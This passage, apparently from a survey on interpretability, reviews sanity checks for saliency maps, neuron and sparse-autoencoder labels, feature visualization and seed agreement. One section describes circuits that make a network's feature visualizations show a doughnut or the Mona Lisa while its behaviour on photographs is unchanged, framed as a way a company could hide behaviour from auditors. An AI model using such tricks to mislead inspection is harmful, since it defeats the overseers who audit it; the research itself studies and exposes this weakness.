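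We can write the rule for layer *l* as a matrix *Z*ₗ. Each column describes how one neuron's relevance is split among the neurons below, so its entries are never negative and add up to 1. If the vector *v* selects the class, the map is

$$
\text{map} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v
$$

Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, provided that the sequence settles down and that its limit has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix has the form *c*γᵀ, where *c* and γ are fixed vectors, so

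$$
(c\,\gamma^{T})\,v = (\gamma^{T} v)\,c
$$

The expression in brackets on the right is a single number, so changing the class changes only the scale of the map. Rescaling the map for display removes this difference.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The relevance for "cat" starts as (1, 0) and the relevance for "dog" as (0, 1).

| Layers passed | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" | Difference in first entry |
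|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) | 0.008 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 0.3 times its previous size, and both maps approach (0.57, 0.43). After ten layers they differ by about six millionths. Every step replaces the two vectors with non-negative mixtures of the same two columns, which brings them closer together. Matrices with negative entries can avoid this. For example, the matrix with columns (0.7, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.7) rotates every vector by the same angle and shrinks it by the same factor, so "cat" and "dog" stay at right angles after any number of layers.

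The order of the layers also matters. Relevance passes backward from the output through the last layers first, and the earlier layers then shrink any differences those layers made. The map therefore mostly reflects the layers nearest the image.

Sixt and colleagues used one of these LRP rules to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. After they scaled both maps to the range 0 to 1, the difference between them was 0.000371. They then compared the maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 images. For the affected methods, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1, the value for identical maps. For the other methods, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.

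DeepLIFT was the only method with modified backward rules that did not converge. It compares the image with a reference, such as a blurred copy, and tracks positive and negative relevance separately. The two mix at each layer because relevance changes sign when it passes through a negative weight. Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing to test whether it prevented convergence. Each kind of relevance then passed through a chain of non-negative matrices, and DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

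The proof covers some layers and methods less well than others. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones, and sometimes only within each region of the image. For one method, PatternAttribution, the evidence is a measurement rather than a theorem. Guided Backpropagation also fails for a separate reason, which Nie and colleagues described.

Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why more users had not noticed the problem. Nobody knows the correct map, so users can easily blame a strange one on the network. Most pictures in the standard image collections also show only one kind of object, and a map that highlights that object looks right for any class. The problem may do little harm in some uses. One study had used LRP to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local detail predicts the disease and little in the image is evidence against it.

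### Did the test measure the method or the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a good method could fail the randomization test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network marks the digit, and a correct map for a random network may mark it too. The maps would then be similar because of the task, and their similarity would not be evidence about the method.

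In causal terms, the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the network learns and which images the researcher tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of the model on the map of an image *x* as an average over tasks:

$$
\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big)\, \Pr(T = t \mid X = x)
$$

Here *S*(*x*; *M*) is the map, *M*ₜ is a network trained on task *t*, and *M*′ is a random network. The original test used only ordinary tasks, in which the maps for *M*ₜ and *M*′ may coincide for reasons other than the method ignoring the model.

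They then designed tasks in which the correct maps for a trained network and a random one should differ. In one task, each input was a pair of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The Guided Backpropagation map for the random network covered both photographs, while the map for the trained network covered only the espresso. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks.

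The result shows that the method's maps depend on the model to some extent, but it is compatible with the mechanism that Nie and colleagues found. A network that must ignore baboons can learn early filters that respond weakly to them, and early filters shape these maps. Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks with each other, so a change in the early layers is enough to explain their result. The cat and dog comparison is harder to explain away, because it keeps the image and the network fixed and changes only the class being explained. Correct maps for two classes might well mark the same region, but they would be unlikely to agree almost pixel for pixel.

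Evidence from other architectures also supports the mechanism. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three networks that locate objects in photographs, and found that the outcome depended more on the network than on the saliency method. Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0. That network has no ReLUs, so the extra rule never applies and the method reduces to the ordinary gradient.

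### What a random network still has in common with the original

A second criticism, made by Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, is that noise scores very well on the test. SSIM depends on how strongly two maps vary together, and independent noise maps do not vary together. A program that drew a new random map each time would therefore get an almost perfect score while explaining nothing. Gradient maps of deep networks are notoriously noisy, so part of their success in 2018 may have come from the noise.

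Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should survive partial randomization to some extent. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the patch can't affect the output, even when the later layers are randomized. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Its class scores before and after a layer was randomized remained strongly correlated, so the maps should have stayed similar too.

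Strong activations also tend to stay important under random weights. Suppose two groups of neurons are equally large, one is ten times as active as the other, and all the neurons have random weights with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is at most about 3 per cent, by a theorem in the paper.

The criticism has some experimental support. Binder and colleagues blurred the image regions that ranked highest in each map and measured how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did substantially better than the gradient methods, although the gradient methods had done better in the randomization test. Several members of the group had helped invent LRP, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

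A saliency method can score well on occlusion tests and still ignore the class, because on photographs with a single object, a map that outlines the object for every class will often cover the pixels that matter. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), the results of occlusion tests also depend on the size of the hidden regions, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the true one.

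Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all, and advise against using it to rank the methods that pass. Their arguments about partial randomization do not apply to the cat and dog result, which did not involve randomization.

### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the test to meet these objections. Their first version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that noise in a method's maps improves its score less. The gradient methods did worse on this version. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, which suggests that noise explains part of the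 original differences but far from all.

The second version drops the comparison between maps. It randomizes the whole network and asks whether the map has become more disordered:

$$
q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}
$$

where *e* is the original map, *ê* is the map for the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a map's values, a measure of how evenly they spread over their range. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. An edge detector scores exactly 0, as it should, because its map does not change. The measure has a blind spot, however. Entropy takes no account of where the values lie, so a map whose pixels all moved to new places would score 0 as well.

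Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and image dataset. No method was best on all four, and none produced maps as disordered as a random map, even when the whole network was random.

### Vision transformers and current practice

Vision transformers divide an image into patches, which exchange information through a mechanism called attention. Many have no convolutional filters beyond the first step, so the theory of Nie and colleagues does not directly apply to them, and researchers have had to test transformer maps separately. Two methods built for transformers passed these tests in 2025. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomizing the attention layers from the top down destroyed its maps, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found large changes in the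 maps of a transformer designed to be interpretable. In both cases, the developers tested their own methods.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a less clear result. After full randomization of a transformer, the model's built-in maps still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, a failure by that measure. But the ranking of the patches was negatively correlated with the original ranking, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.0) rank their two patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.98. Two other methods, a form of attention rollout and RISE, also kept a cosine similarity near 1 while their rankings deteriorated.

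SSIM can overstate or understate how similar two maps are. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and examined a new variant of LRP. The maps hardly changed by rank correlation (about 1.00) and edge directions (about 0.99), but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues, and reports similarity scores for a fully randomized network, which avoids the problem of layers that keep their trained weights. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studies satellite and aerial images, uses the entropy version of the randomization test by Hedström and colleagues and a comparison between classes like the one for cat and dog.

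Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, studied eleven networks, two of them vision transformers, on chest X-rays and pictures of pets. Pretraining on a large image collection made the saliency maps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently put more of the map inside the area that people had marked as relevant.

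Researchers still use the original test, mostly as a screen, and some have applied the same random-weight control to probes and sparse autoencoders. *FedXCrop* (November 2026) ran the cascading version on 40 images, using a network that recognises apple leaf diseases. Randomizing the classifier alone reduced the rank correlation between the maps from before and after to 0.39 for Grad-CAM, but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad had pointed to the diseased spots more often than Grad-CAM, but much of its map did not depend on what the classifier had learned, so the paper advises caution in reading that advantage as a sign of a better explanation.

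## Labels that hold on every example shown: neurons, concepts and feature visualizations

A saliency map concerns one output for one image, but calling a neuron a car detector is a claim about its behavior on every input. Researchers often settle on such a label after looking at the ten or so inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. The label then fits every example they have seen, but it may not describe how the neuron responds to other inputs.

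### How a neuron gets its label

To label a neuron, researchers run a large collection of images or sentences through the model, sort them by the neuron's activation, and look for something the top few have in common. They can do the same with any direction or SAE latent. In automated versions, a language model reads the top examples and writes the label. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, originally came from a procedure of this kind, and mentions earlier evidence that using more than five to ten top examples improves the labels very little.

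The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can agree with one another and still be unrepresentative. Suppose a neuron is active on 10,000 sentences. The 200 that activate it most strongly are all about cars, and the other 9,800 have nothing to do with cars. The label "car neuron" fits every example that anyone is likely to read, but only 2 per cent of the sentences that activate the neuron.

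Ten sentences drawn at random from the 10,000 would almost certainly reveal the problem, since the chance that all ten are about cars is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. The agreement among the top ten is much weaker evidence because the sorting produced it. Researchers have a sensible reason to start at the top, because a strong activation usually affects later layers more than a weak one. But in this example the activations that don't fit the label are 49 times as common as those that do.

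### Clear patterns along random directions

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues measured how easily people find patterns in top examples for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and books. Annotators looked for a pattern in small sets of sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, and others contained the top sentences for a random direction.

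The top examples for random directions showed a coherent pattern about as often as the top examples for neurons. A random direction is an arbitrary mix of neurons, and there is no particular reason to expect training to have made it meaningful. So a coherent set of top examples is poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful part of the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same conclusion.

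The patterns also depended on the collection. A neuron that seemed to represent one simple concept in one collection could show a different pattern in another, although a label that described the neuron itself should have been the same in all four. Someone who had used only one collection would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is that each collection covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, and different collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The second is that sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often alike.

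A made-up two-dimensional example shows how the two effects combine. Each collection contains three tight clusters of sentences, and we measure activation along the arbitrary direction (2, 1).

| Collection | Subject of the sentences | Centre of the cluster | Activation along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Recipes | (5, 1) | 11 |
| First | Sport | (1, 5) | 7 |
| First | Law | (−4, 2) | −6 |
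| Second | Songs | (3, 4) | 10 |
| Second | Timetables | (4, −2) | 6 |
| Second | Weather | (−1, 5) | 3 |

The top examples from the first collection suggest the label "recipes", and those from the second suggest "songs". Either label would recur in every large new sample from its collection, because the same cluster would again supply the top examples. Merging the collections might not help. If there are hundreds of recipes, they fill the top of the list, and the songs come just below the part that people read.

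### Different pictures, different concepts

Network Dissection, or NetDissect, labels neurons in image networks without human judgement at the labelling step. It uses datasets in which people have already marked the objects in every picture. The method compares these marks with the places where a neuron is highly active, and labels the neuron with the concept whose marks overlap most with those places. Anyone who repeats the procedure with the same network and pictures should get the same labels.

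In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of the same network twice, once with ADE20k, a dataset of 19,733 pictures, and once with Pascal, which has 10,103. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. Sixty of the neurons received very different labels. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool-table neuron with ADE20k and a horse neuron with Pascal.

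Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually scored too low on the other to count as a match. This is evidence against a possibility they considered, that such neurons respond to both concepts and each dataset reveals one of them.

They got similar results when they explained whole classes. They fitted a simple formula that predicts the network's answer from the objects in a picture, then picked out the objects with the largest weights. For hockey arenas, the formula based on ADE20k gave the most weight to grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards, while the one based on Pascal used toys and roads. For corn fields, "dog" was among the top concepts only with Pascal. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal pictures but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k pictures, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences caused much of the disagreement.

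A third method, TCAV, represents a concept as a direction, found by training a probe to detect that concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions from the two datasets for 32 concepts that were common enough to test. The average cosine similarity was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet the probes correctly ranked a picture with the concept above one without it about 92 per cent of the time on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal.

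This shows that good accuracy on one dataset is not enough to identify *the* direction for rocks or ceilings. Both directions may still be accurate on their own pictures, since a layer with hundreds of neurons may have many directions that separate the same two groups. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a dataset that resembles the one used to train the network, although few datasets have the necessary concept labels. They tested each method on only one network, so the size of the effect in other networks is uncertain.

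### Pictures made to excite a neuron

Feature visualization seems to avoid the problem of choosing a dataset because it generates an image instead of searching through photographs. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the activation of a chosen unit, such as a neuron. The result might be a surreal picture full of feathers, which researchers take as a sign that the unit detects feathers.

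Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that someone with access to a network can make these pictures show almost anything. They built a circuit around two existing units, *F*, which responds to feathers, and *D*, which responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, *E*, which they had trained to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for a visualization. The circuit's output unit computes, in effect,

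$$
A = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)
$$

where *k* is a very large number. For a natural image, *E* = 1, so the first term is zero and *A* equals *F*. For a visualization, *E* = 0, so the second term is zero and *A* equals *D*. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualization shows a doughnut. Starting again from different noise does not help, because the classifier can recognise the picture as artificial at every stage of the process.

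Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image network, a circuit like this. They could then swap the units' visualizations or replace them with the *Mona Lisa*, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Visualizations activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so a second technique added components that are inactive at ordinary activation levels and dominate at extreme ones. All 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, then had nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

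Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a doughnut circuit, so these experiments matter mainly for audits, where a company could use such a trick to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator. To find out whether unaltered networks have a related problem, Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network processes visualizations and photographs along similar paths. If a visualization for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats.

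They ran the test on the standard Inception-V1, using visualizations of units in its last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. In each layer, they ranked the units by activation for each image and measured how similar the rankings were between pairs of images. They scaled the results so that 1 was typical of two photographs of the same class and 0 was typical of photographs of different classes. Visualizations compared with photographs of the same class scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers, so a photograph of a cat was about as similar to a cat visualization as to a photograph of a pizza. The scores rose only in the last third.

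Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports this, at least for the network and visualization method they tested, but it does not show that a unit's label is wrong. A last-layer unit for cats does respond to cats, and a visualization can suggest the right label even if it activates the unit through an unusual path in the network.

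They also proved a limit on what any such method can guarantee. Suppose a user knows exactly which images produce a unit's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, and has to predict the activation for another image. Guessing halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the visualizations guarantees a smaller error.

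For example, two units might each take a single input between 0 and 1, with their lowest activation (0) at input 0 and their highest (1) at input 1. One might jump to 0.99 almost immediately and then rise slowly, while the other stays below 0.01 until the input is almost 1. Perfect visualizations of the two units would be identical. But at input 0.5 their activations differ by at least 0.98, so any prediction based on the visualizations is wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them.

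Among the function types Geirhos and colleagues examined, accurate prediction was certain only for constant functions and straight-line functions of a single input. This is a worst-case result, so visualizations may still be informative about many real units, but a user cannot tell from the visualization alone whether a given unit is one of them. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining them with real examples, though they note that others have shown how to manipulate real examples too.

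### Averages that hide opposite effects

A pattern can also appear to hold for a whole dataset because researchers report only the average. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a short note on the forum LessWrong, describes this problem in experiments that change something inside a model and measure the effect on its output. If the average effect has the expected sign, researchers often conclude that their hypothesis is true, although it may hold for only some inputs.

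Suppose that strengthening a certain latent raises the model's score for the right answer by 2 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 3 points on another 30. The average effect is

$$
\frac{70 \times 2 + 30 \times (-3)}{100} = +0.5
$$

A researcher who reports only the average will conclude that the latent helps slightly, although it doesn't help slightly on any prompt. New samples with the same mix of prompts will keep giving averages near +0.5. On a dataset with 30 prompts of the first kind and 70 of the second, the same model gives an average of −1.5.

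The note reports a milder version, found while studying how a model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". One latent seemed important across the whole dataset, but it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as it does here, and not when the sentence began with "Mary and John".

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors on 40 datasets. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to encourage some behaviour. In several of the datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. Part of this variation in effect depended on whether the desired answer was option A or option B, although the researchers had balanced the options when they made the vectors. A vector that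 seems to represent a trait such as self-awareness may therefore partly represent something about the format of the question.

Reporting the spread as well as the average would give some warning. In the example with 100 prompts, the standard deviation is about 2.3, more than four times the average effect. But a large spread does not show which prompts differ or why. The note's author warns in a comment that dividing the data in different ways until the pattern looks clean would be fishing for a result.

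### Testing a label on other examples

These cases are a reason to test a label on examples that researchers choose independently of it. For the supposed car neuron, they could draw random sentences from every level of activation, including weak and zero. They could also collect sentences about cars without checking whether the neuron responds to them, then repeat both steps with a different kind of text.

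Testing in both directions matters because top examples show only whether the inputs that activate a neuron fit its label, not whether other inputs that fit the label also activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active only for the dogs and the cat.

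| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a neuron responds to pets. Every image that activates it also fits the label "animal", so checking only those images won't reveal that "animal" is too broad. Checking only images that fit the label won't reveal that "dog" is too narrow, because every dog image activates the neuron. Overlap is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one. Only the correct label gets a perfect score. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on whether they could tell a correct label from one that was much too narrow or too broad. Only five passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation.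 Correlation failed when it was calculated on a mixture of the most strongly activating examples and random ones, which is a common shortcut.

Published labels of latents sometimes fail simple tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generated texts to match Neuronpedia's description of one latent as responding to web development instructions. None of the texts activated the latent, which responded to a much narrower topic, the programming language Dart. Another latent, which supposedly detected third-person singular verbs, actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) compared several coffee-related latents on a range of coffee terms and found that their descriptions poorly predicted which latent would respond to which terms.

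A latent can also fail to activate on texts similar to its top examples, and reading those examples would not reveal this. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures without using labels. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and checked whether these activated the latent too. Of 1,347 latents that scored very well on an automated test of interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79 per cent of a sample of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83 per cent of further real examples, so poor writing by the language model does not explain the failures.

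The 82 latents are about 6 per cent of the total, which suggests that most latents with coherent examples do respond to similar text. But this figure may be too low, because before the test Tian and colleagues excluded nearly four fifths of the latents they sampled, mainly because the latents were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples.

### Automated scores

Since an SAE can have a million latents, researchers often use one language model to write the labels and another to test them. In a test called fuzzing, the second model reads a label and some short texts with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that Neuronpedia's program prepared these texts in a way that revealed the correct answers. On average, it marked 3.6 words or word fragments in texts that did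 not activate the latent and 1.9 in texts that did.

A simple rule could therefore score well by counting the marks, without using the label. Given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, the rule scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, where 0.5 is chance. A version without that information scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the language models. High scores on such a test are weak evidence that the label is correct, even if the language models did not exploit the marks.

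Chen also ran a fairer test, in which a model used the label to predict how strongly the latent would respond to each word in ordinary text. The predictions had an average correlation with the actual activations of 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between latents. The labels therefore contained some information, though far less than a perfect description would. Chen did not find that published rankings of SAEs or latents were wrong.

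Other results cast doubt on the rankings of individual latents. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents on different random samples of text from the same collection. On three of the four measures, the ten best latents in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The average scores and the wording of the labels stayed fairly stable, so checking only the labels would not have revealed the problem.

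Changing to another collection of text had a similar effect, but this is harder to interpret because a low score on Wikipedia may be correct for a latent that responds to computer code. That cannot easily explain why the rankings also disagreed between the Pile and C4, which van der Ben and colleagues both treat as general web text.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used labelled latents to find known differences between collections of text, such as the genre of film descriptions. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the five most relevant labels scored 0.75 on average for genre and 0.8 for differences in tone. To write new labels, they show a language model ten random phrases that activate the latent and ten that don't, rather than only the phrases that activate it most strongly.

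### What new examples cannot settle

A label that fails on a new kind of text may only need a narrower scope. "Mentions of dogs in news reports" could be accurate even if the latent doesn't activate on dogs in novels. Even when a label fits the new text, a rival label may fit it too. Researchers have to think of the rival, such as "male neuron" for the "doctor neuron", before they know which examples would rule it out.

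A label that correctly predicts a unit's activation on every input describes what activates the unit, but not how the model uses it. For example, we could choose a random direction in one of BERT's middle layers and describe exactly which sentences activate it. That description would correctly predict every activation even if the later layers didn't use that direction.

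## Features that recur across training seeds

A latent can have an accurate label and still depend on the random starting weights of one training run. In one large test of SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting weights, only about 30 per cent of the latents in one SAE had a counterpart in another. Researchers later found that recurring latents matter more to the model's predictions than the rest. But a latent that doesn't recur isn't necessarily wrong, and even one that recurs in every run may not be a unit that the model computes with.

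### Matching latents between two SAEs

To rewrite a layer's activations *h*, an SAE computes a list *z* of latent activations. The sum of the latents' directions, weighted by *z*, is the approximation *ĥ*. Training minimises

$$
\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \alpha\, S(z)
$$

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. *S*(*z*) is a penalty for using many latents, and α sets its strength. Standard SAEs use an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latent activations. TopK SAEs don't need a penalty, because they keep only the *k* largest latent activations for each input and set the rest to zero.

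The order of the latents is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one SAE has no particular connection to latent 12 in another. Researchers therefore match latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. Pairing each latent with its nearest neighbour can match two latents to the same one. For example, if *A*₁ has cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with *B*₁ and *B*₂, and *A*₂ has cosines of 0.92 and 0.50, both are nearest to *B*₁. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which here pairs *A*₁ with *B*₂ and *A*₂ with *B*₁ for a total of 1.82 instead of 1.45. In practice, the two methods usually give almost the same matches.

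Most studies count a pair of latents as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 46 degrees. This is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions even the closest of 100,000 random directions would normally have a cosine below 0.2 with a given latent. But it is a loose standard, because at a cosine of 0.7 only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

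### How much two runs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the SAEs' starting weights. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the approximation. They called a latent shared if both directions matched the same latent in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

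Comparing more sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while adding latents or allowing more of them to be active at once reduced it. On GPT-2, standard SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

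Latents without a counterpart in the other SAE often had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

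### When two SAEs have to agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the strongest case for seed agreement as evidence. They argue that well-chosen SAEs can agree much more than this, and that researchers should routinely measure how much they do. Their argument starts from a theorem about when sparse decompositions are unique. Two SAEs must learn the same directions, apart from their order and scale, if four conditions hold:

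- Each input activates at most *k* latents.
- Both SAEs rebuild the data with no error.
- Different combinations of up to *k* latents always add up to different activations. This is the spark condition.
- The data contain a rich enough set of combinations.

The spark condition can be illustrated in two dimensions with three latents whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only one latent can be active at a time, each point has at most one description. If two can be active, the point (1, 1) could come from the third latent alone or from the first two together, and the data don't determine which.

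Real SAEs do not meet all these conditions. They leave some error, and the theorem's guarantee on coverage requires an enormous amount of data. For *n* latents it uses

$$
k \binom{n}{k}^2
$$

suitably chosen examples. With 16 latents and *k* = 3 this is 940,800. With 16,384 latents and *k* = 20, the settings of one SAE in the same paper, it is about 10¹³³, while the SAE trained on 500 million word fragments. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

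Even where the theorem applies, it compares the SAEs only with each other. Song and colleagues see it as an advantage that their version needs no assumption about the true features, but this also limits what the theorem can show, because two SAEs could converge on a unique decomposition that later layers do not use. When the conditions fail, the training loss can favour the same wrong features in every run.

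### Agreement compared with the truth

Song and colleagues tested whether agreement indicates correctness by creating artificial activations from known features. They scored recovery as the average cosine between latents and their matched true features, and agreement as the average cosine between matched latents from different runs. Both scores ignore sign and range from 0 to 1. In the first test, with 16 true features and 16 latents, the TopK SAE scored about 0.97 on both. A standard SAE scored only 0.63 on recovery, and its agreement was correspondingly low. Agreement rose with recovery during training, so in this setting a researcher could have used agreement to judge an SAE without knowing the true features.

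The correspondence weakened when the number of latents did not match the number of true features.

| Setting | True features | Latents | Recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Too many latents | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Too few, features in one group | 800 | 80 | 0.742 | 0.621 |
| Too few, features in 100 groups | 800 | 80 | 0.746 | 0.665 |

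With too many latents, the SAE found nearly all the true features, but the runs disagreed more. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match the same feature well, so different runs end up with different ones. The scoring also contributes, because recovery counts only the 80 best-matched latents, while agreement counts all 160.

The last two rows show the opposite problem. In these tests, only features from the same group could occur together. Dividing the features into more groups steadily raised agreement but did not change recovery. The increase is small, but a researcher who saw only the agreement scores would have concluded that the SAEs were improving.

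A recovery of 0.74 is also less impressive than it sounds. The artificial activations in the grouping tests had only 20 dimensions, and in a space that small, a random direction has an average cosine of about 0.67 with the nearest of 800 random features. The score also leaves out the 720 or more true features that have no latent. Song and colleagues consider having too few latents the realistic case for language models, which probably represent far more concepts than any SAE has latents.

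They also warn about setting *k* too low. High agreement with poor reconstruction may indicate "consistent but incomplete feature recovery", because every run merges or drops the same features. They report recovery but not agreement for their experiment on this, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Barez and colleagues recommend publishing agreement across seeds alongside reconstruction error, which would at least let readers notice the combination.

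On real language models, the best TopK SAEs reached an agreement of 0.82 for Pythia-160M and 0.79 for Gemma-2-2B. Common latents agreed most. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between latents and their partners was 0.96 for the most common latents and 0.51 for the rarest. Pairs with similar directions also had similar labels, so the matches are not just a coincidence of geometry. Nobody knows the true features of these models, so we don't know how well the SAEs recovered them.

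### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

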